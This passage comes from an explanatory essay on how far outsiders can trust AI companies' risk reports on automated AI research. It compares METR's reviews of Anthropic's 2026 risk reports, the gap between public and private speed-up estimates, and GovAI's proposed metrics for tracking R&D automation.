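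That trust is in dispute. Mother Jones reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. One sceptic of intelligence explosions wrote that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but companies still decide who gets access. thezvi would like the US Congress to demand the full report.

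### Two risk reports and their reviews

Readers can partly judge how far to trust Anthropic's own summaries by comparing what the company tells the public with what it tells METR. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

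METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own later tests showed that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of those fields. Readers couldn't inspect much of Anthropic's original evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey, and gave only a summary of the survey's results.

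*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page August report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Scores on a saturated test no longer distinguish a model that is just good enough from one that is far better.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

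The public and private wording differed here. Brinsa reports that in the public version, AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems plainly right given how uncertain the figure was.

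The absence of redactions doesn't guarantee much either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered a different part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have blocked the review, and it redacted nothing. But the reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that METR had for its November assessment, so they had less confidential information to disclose.

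### Figures that companies could publish

Companies could let outsiders check more premises without handing over their methods. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a team led by Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI proposes metrics for tracking how much of AI research is done by AI, how fast AI improves, and whether people can still oversee the work. The team considers three of the metrics relatively easy for companies to track: the number of researchers, how the company divides its computation between uses, and the share of research spending that goes on capital such as chips instead of staff.

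These figures closely match the inputs missing from the growth models. The parameter r measures progress relative to the number of researchers and the amount of computation. The division of computation would show how much goes to running AI agents, which helps determine whether Anthropic's loop can sustain itself. The capital share bears on whether chips can replace people, but Whitfill and Wu found that a rising share has two explanations, and outsiders would need the other figures to choose between them.

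A fourth metric, how researchers spend their time, is harder to collect but could be unusually informative. In Kwa's calculation, researchers now spend anywhere from almost none to nearly all of their time coding, depending on how easily code can replace other work. Even a rough survey of working hours could rule out one end of that range.

Chan and colleagues warn that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and recommend reading several together. They also suggest randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI, which are more reliable than staff surveys but take far more work. Outsiders can already estimate headcount and how computation is divided from public sources, without waiting for the companies.

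Chan and colleagues propose that companies report the more sensitive figures, such as the division of computation and the capital share, to governments in confidence, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public. This would address Anthropic's worry about helping competitors. But if one company's research accelerated sharply while the others' did not, which is the case that matters most here, an industry total could show little change.
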